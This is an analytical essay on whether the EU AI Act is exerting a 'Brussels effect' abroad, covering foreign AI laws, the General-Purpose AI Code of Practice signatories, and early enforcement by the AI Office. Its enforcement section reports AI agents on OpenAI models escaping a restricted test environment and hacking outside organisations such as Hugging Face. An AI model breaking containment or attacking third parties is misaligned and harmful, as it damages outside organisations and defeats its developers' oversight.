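Commentators in 2025 cited a count of foreign laws from another article by Bologa for CEPA. She wrote that her study had found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act, and that both bills were stuck in their legislatures. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand had chosen lighter approaches. Bologa does not explain in the article how similar a law had to be to count, and the total depends heavily on that threshold. She herself describes two Peruvian laws that echo the EU's and a South Korean law that borrows its language.

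Canada should probably come off the list. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, before Parliament since 2022, lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Brazil's bill, which sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk, passed the Senate in December 2024 after industry lobbying had softened some of the high-risk provisions. It was still in the lower house at the end of 2025. Peru had already enacted laws, but analysts doubted that its authorities could enforce them.

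South Korea is the hardest case to classify. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of "high-impact" systems to file a risk review with a ministry. Outside certification is voluntary, and fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for banned uses. Bologa treated the law as a lighter, growth-minded alternative to the EU's. Bradford called it "a version of the A.I. Act". Both descriptions are defensible, because the law adopts the EU's idea of singling out risky uses but omits most of its enforcement system. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung had expected roughly the opposite, that other countries would copy the EU's list of duties more readily than its choice of which systems to regulate.

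A count of countries also leaves out American states. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, but in August 2025 it delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. Norway is adopting the whole Act, but this adds little to the case for a Brussels effect because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members adopt EU single-market law by treaty.

Bologa offered several reasons for the slow uptake besides the complexity Pagallo had criticised. The EU had legislated before the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had finished their own work on AI, and the Act makes companies pay for documentation and checks before they sell anything. These explanations are plausible, but she did not check them against the reasons lawmakers in the other countries gave. Switzerland's case suggests that a government can reject the Act and still be influenced by it. The Swiss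 chose narrow changes to existing laws but wanted these to stay compatible with EU rules to protect Swiss exporters.

### Who changed their mind

Bradford made three statements that look inconsistent at first. In April 2025 she published "Europe Could Lose What Makes it Great" in *Foreign Affairs*. She later summarized the essay as a warning to the EU not to throw away its greatest strength in the digital era, its protection of users' rights and fair markets. In August she wrote in the *New York Times* that the Brussels effect "could at least partly hold" for AI. The same essay appeared in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025). In an interview published in March 2026 in Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), she said that "the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us".

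All three depend on the EU holding firm. In April Bradford feared that it would not. In August she thought it was doing so, and pointed out that Brussels had agreed to buy American energy and weapons but had conceded nothing on technology. By March 2026 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, and she said that Europe's resolve had "wavered under US pressure and internal doubts". She had revised her judgment of the EU's will, but she still thought the market gave Europe leverage. In May, in Barkin and Bradford (2026), *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?*, she said that the EU accounted for 20–25% of many American technology giants' revenue. She also said that capitulation had failed because each concession invited further demands, though she did not name the concessions.

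Bradford made a second revision in the March interview, which has had less attention than the phrase about the high-water mark. She said companies used to follow the strictest standard everywhere to keep things simple, but now "the toughest standard might earn them punishment elsewhere". Her example was content moderation, where removing a post to satisfy European law might provoke a backlash in America. In the 2022 comparison of one version with two, such punishment lowers R₁, the earnings of the EU-compliant version outside Europe, and so makes a separate European version more attractive. The argument is weaker for much of the AI Act, because an American politician has less reason to object if a company tests its model for security flaws or keeps better records.

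In early 2025, practising lawyers saw little sign of companies splitting their compliance programmes. In *Will Trump 2.0 Kill off the Brussels Effect?*, Bartram and Witney expected that global businesses "will not rush to make radical changes", partly because American deregulation might not outlast the administration. But they were writing about bribery, climate reporting and diversity programmes, and they acknowledged that a single worldwide standard might later stop being the best choice.

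Csernatoni had already doubted the Act's global reach in March 2024. Her forecast had barely changed by May 2025, but her explanation for it was almost completely different. In 2024 she pointed to the many other international efforts to govern AI: the G7 had its code of conduct, 28 governments had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the Council of Europe was drafting a treaty. In 2025 she wrote that the EU's own deregulatory turn "might erode the Brussels effect", and gave the withdrawal of the liability directive as the best example of that turn.

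Csernatoni also thought the EU was giving up influence for very little in return. Like Bradford, she blamed Europe's weakness in AI mainly on causes other than regulation, and she said looser rules would do nothing about the nearly 70% of the European cloud market held by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Bradford and Csernatoni are right, Draghi's diagnosis led the Commission to choose the wrong remedy. Csernatoni conceded, however, that a reputation for strict rules can deter founders and investors even if the rules themselves are manageable.

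### Mutual learning, or a "Brussels Agenda"

Two writers who joined the debate in the second half of 2025 wanted to replace the Brussels effect as a way of thinking about the Act. Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, proposed "experimentalist governance", Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of how governments act when they share a problem, do not know which remedy works, and have no central authority to decide for them. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows what seems to succeed. Their laws may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ. On this view, the EU will learn about as much from other governments' laws as they learn from the EU's.

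Crum gave three reasons why AI suits this theory better than data protection did. AI's risks are much less certain, whereas privacy law could build on long-established rights. Companies may welcome some regulation because customers will not trust AI just because companies vouch for it. And the AI market may not become concentrated in a few giant companies, as the market for internet platforms did. He added that the Act is procedural and leaves much to be settled later, which makes it a poor template but a reasonable experiment.

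The events of 2025 fit the theory only in part. Governments borrowed selectively, as South Korea did in its law. But experimentalism also depends on governments wanting to cooperate, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even the Paris summit's general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and every EU member state supported. In Crum's theory, regulators also revise their rules based on experience, but the EU used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the high-risk duties before any company had had to follow them. Regulators had learned that the standards were late, but they could not yet tell whether the duties worked.

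Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, agreed that the old effect was weaker for AI, but he wanted Europe to do more rather than expect less. His *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (November 2025) called the effect "relatively passive" because it depends on foreign companies coming to the single market. Meanwhile, the United States and China were using subsidies and export controls, and many countries wanted their own language models, trained on their own languages. Demand for national models could matter a good deal for the de facto effect, because EU market rules don't apply to a model that a country builds for domestic use and never sells in Europe.

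Mok proposed a three-part "Brussels Agenda", under which Europe would keep its commitment to rights and the rule of law, put more effort into international standards and less into regulation alone, and defend the system in which engineers, companies and civil society help govern the internet alongside governments. Most of this relies on diplomacy rather than the pull of Europe's market. Mok also called for European unity and determination, while reporting that France and Germany were among those complaining that the Act burdened start-ups.

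### The case for waiting

Defenders of the original prediction can reply that little of it has failed yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties without repealing them, and the duties for general-purpose models went ahead. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* also judged the economic conditions for the effect relatively undiminished: Europe's weight as an importer of digital services, its open markets and the lack of alternative global standards. It argued that if the effect did fade, the cause would be overconfident European lawmakers who neglected the quality of their rules.

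The argument that it was too early to judge is strongest when applied to whether other governments would copy the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung counted the GDPR's imitators six years after the EU adopted it, whereas Bologa counted the AI Act's imitators only about a year after it entered into force. Bologa accepted that a scandal involving AI could still prompt governments to look for a ready-made law. In August 2025, Crum also thought it was too early to judge whether the Act was setting the global standard.

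Bradford warned, however, that reopening the Act so soon risked its credibility and sent mixed signals while many governments were drafting their own laws and looking to Europe. Because of the delay, a legislature that wanted to copy the high-risk rules in 2026 would have had to choose between the original and the new dates, with no evidence from Europe about how the duties worked. Companies also have more time to comply. LinkedIn, Engler's best example of a likely de facto effect, does not have to meet the high-risk duties even in Europe until December 2027.

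## Did the Code of Practice signings support a narrower prediction?

By mid-2025, the best remaining case for a de facto effect was limited to the few companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The 2022 forecasters had thought some of these companies would probably sell one EU-compliant model worldwide. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, was an early test of how they would respond to the EU's rules, and most of them signed it.

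### What the Code asks, and what a signature is worth

Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting with companies and other interested groups. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast, was one of the chairs, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

Two of the Code's three chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes how to set up a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They must write a framework that explains how they assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and they must report serious incidents. They send the framework to the AI Office,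 the part of the Commission that supervises them, and have to publish a summary only where that helps to manage the risk.

Signing the Code adds no legal duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the Code is meant to help companies meet obligations they already have under the Act. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, while other developers have to convince the AI Office in some other way. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

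### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were on the first list. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories. Five are large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha are known mainly for their language models. The other eleven are Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI signed one chapter. Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which Germany and France were suspected of protecting in the 2023 dispute, signed the code. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers, did not sign.

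The signatories gave different reasons for signing. Anthropic said that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported. OpenAI called the Code a framework for complying with the Act, but most of its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, promoted its plans for data centres, schools and start-ups in Europe. OpenAI also described EU countries as among its top markets. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

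Google signed the code but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. It described other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as over-reach, as quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but must prove by other means that it does.

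Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)). The Act still applies to Meta, but the refusal shows that a large American company could turn the Commission down, which weakens the US administration's complaint about force.

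### Why a signature is not yet a de facto effect

A company may sign the Code just to make compliance easier in the EU. There is a de facto Brussels effect only if the company also applies the Code's commitments outside the EU and would not have done so without the EU's rules.

It also matters if the company keeps products out of Europe or releases them there later. It then avoids the EU's rules for those products while they are withheld, and customers elsewhere get the version it would have sold them anyway. In 2024, Meta kept its new image-processing Llama models out of the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, although that dispute was mostly about data protection.

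The answer probably differs by chapter of the Code. As with the Act's own duties, safety testing could easily benefit people outside Europe, while companies need not share documentation there. The effect of the copyright chapter is harder to predict. Excluding a European publisher's work from the training data changes the model for everyone, but a company could also train on the work and defend that decision later in court.

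Meta is an imperfect comparison for the companies that signed the Code, because the Act binds Meta too and Meta may differ from them in ways that explain both its refusal to sign and its safety practices. If the signatories improved their practices in America and Meta did not, the Code might be the reason, but so might those differences.

### One developer's safety framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. It revised the policy in April 2025, three months before the Code was published. The policy covers OpenAI's models wherever it sells them, so the safety commitments apply outside Europe.

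It is much less clear that Europe caused them. OpenAI links its original framework to the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the revision partly to commitments it made at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. It also says that its own work informed the Code. If so, the influence ran largely from the company to Brussels. Anthropic similarly says that the Code's required safety frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published nearly two years earlier. Both companies have an interest in presenting themselves as pioneers, but the dates support their accounts.

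The April revision is a slightly weaker case than the original because drafts of the Code had been public since November 2024, and OpenAI could have been preparing for it. A version published after July 2025 would be evidence of a de facto effect if it included a measure from the Code that OpenAI had not already promised and applied that measure to models sold outside Europe.

The Code could also make a company's existing policy harder to weaken, even if it added nothing to that policy. A company can weaken a voluntary policy at any time. In its April revision, OpenAI said that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that has signed the Code has to maintain an adequate framework for Europe whatever its competitors do. If it uses the same framework everywhere, Americans benefit from that commitment too. This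 would be a Brussels effect, but it would be visible only if a company had a reason to abandon its policy and kept it because of the EU.

Little evidence suggests that OpenAI has kept its most advanced tools out of Europe. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, the company says that since May 2026 it has worked with European agencies and infrastructure operators to give defenders access to its advanced cybersecurity capabilities. However, this is one programme for selected users, and OpenAI chose the example, so it is weak evidence about the company's other products.

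### Did California and New York copy the Code?

Two American state laws from late 2025 resemble the Code's safety and security chapter. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, has similar requirements. If lawmakers took these requirements from the Code, the two laws would be good examples of a de jure effect in the country whose federal government most opposed EU technology rules.

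The history of the California and New York laws suggests that they did not originate with the Code. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, about six weeks before the first draft of the Code appeared. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53's transparency rules on their report. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final Code was published. The clearest copying was by New York from California, since Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 before she signed it, and she said that it built on California's framework.

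The laws also differ significantly from the Code. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It has no equivalent of the Code's copyright chapter. It requires developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code mainly has them send theirs to the regulator.

Company practice probably explains most of the resemblance between the Code and the two state bills, because several developers had published safety frameworks by 2024 and lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany could all draw on them. Some borrowing is possible, since drafts of the Code were public while both bills were before their legislatures. But Siegmann and Anderljung had warned in 2022 that resemblance proves little without a traceable link.

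OpenAI's lobbying in California resembled the corporate lobbying in Bradford's theory but had a different motive. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom and suggested that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Exporters in Bradford's theory lobby because they want their domestic rivals to bear the same costs. OpenAI wanted to keep its own costs down by avoiding a separate set of duties in each state.

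### From Washington to Tokyo

Optimists had some grounds for hope in 2025. Even CEPA, which published Bologa's sceptical count of foreign laws, allowed that a few technology giants might find it cheaper to build once to EU specifications, and that their suppliers would then have to meet them too. The FAR.AI talk went further, with a subtitle that presented the Code as a step towards a global standard, and the speaker stressed that nearly all the companies that mattered had signed. The signings are a good reason to take the Code seriously, but they do not establish what those companies do outside Europe.

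In 2026 the optimists could point to a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of disclosures by 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the companies that cited the AI Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation described this as evidence of a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based", Hajdari reported for Euronews in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. American companies were the largest national group, with 35% of the non-EU total.

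Only 13% of the companies surveyed had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act, or about 205 companies (7% of the sample). About 96 of the 205, or 47%, were outside the EU, and roughly 34 of those were American. Whether 47% is a high share depends on how many of the companies surveyed were European.

Hajdari opens by saying that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act covers non-EU companies whose AI people use in the EU. Many of the 96 companies may therefore have been describing a law that already applied to part of their business. If a company in Tokyo mentions the Act because it sells to Germany, that doesn't show that the Act has changed how it treats customers in Japan.

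The survey found that only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do this. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected human oversight to spread less readily than most of the other high-risk duties. The low figure is consistent with that expectation but hardly tests it, because the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duty even in Europe.

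The Brussels Times opinion essay *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* used the same survey data to argue that it was too soon to dismiss the effect. The author expected global companies to find separate AI governance systems too complex and risky to run. But the essay also noted that some American firms had responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services, and it accepted that "influence is not the same as impact". Because it relies on the same survey, its argument for a revival adds no new evidence.

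Critics of the Act also assumed that it greatly influenced American companies. Nagrath (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that US firms would bear most of the cost. Of the 12 developers whose models had probably passed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, seven were American and one was European. American chatbots had more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones had 0.03%. These figures help explain who signed the Code, because American developers had a large European business to protect and Chinese developers had very little.

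The Act limits fines for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Nagrath, using Microsoft as an example, emphasised the 7% limit, which applies to banned uses. On Microsoft's 2025 revenue of $281.7 billion, a 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion and a 7% fine about $19.7 billion. The 3% fine would still be nearly two-thirds of the $13 billion a year that Nagrath gives for Microsoft's AI business, so the threat of a fine is serious if companies believe that the Commission will impose one.

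### Has the Commission used its powers?

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. During that year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with companies, which it still prefers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office can now also demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

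The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, had found the Office very cooperative until then and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

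By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July, for example, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. The EU seems not to have fined either company by early December.

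The investigation may expose a gap in the law. OpenAI's models had escaped from a restricted test environment, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the *New York Times* pointed out in an article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the exemption applies, the EU has no rule to export for one of the most dangerous stages of development. A developer might still improve its containment everywhere after such an incident, but for its own reasons rather than because of the Act.

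Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Staffing is part of the problem. The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

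A fine is also politically very risky. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The six-month mark is 2 February 2027.
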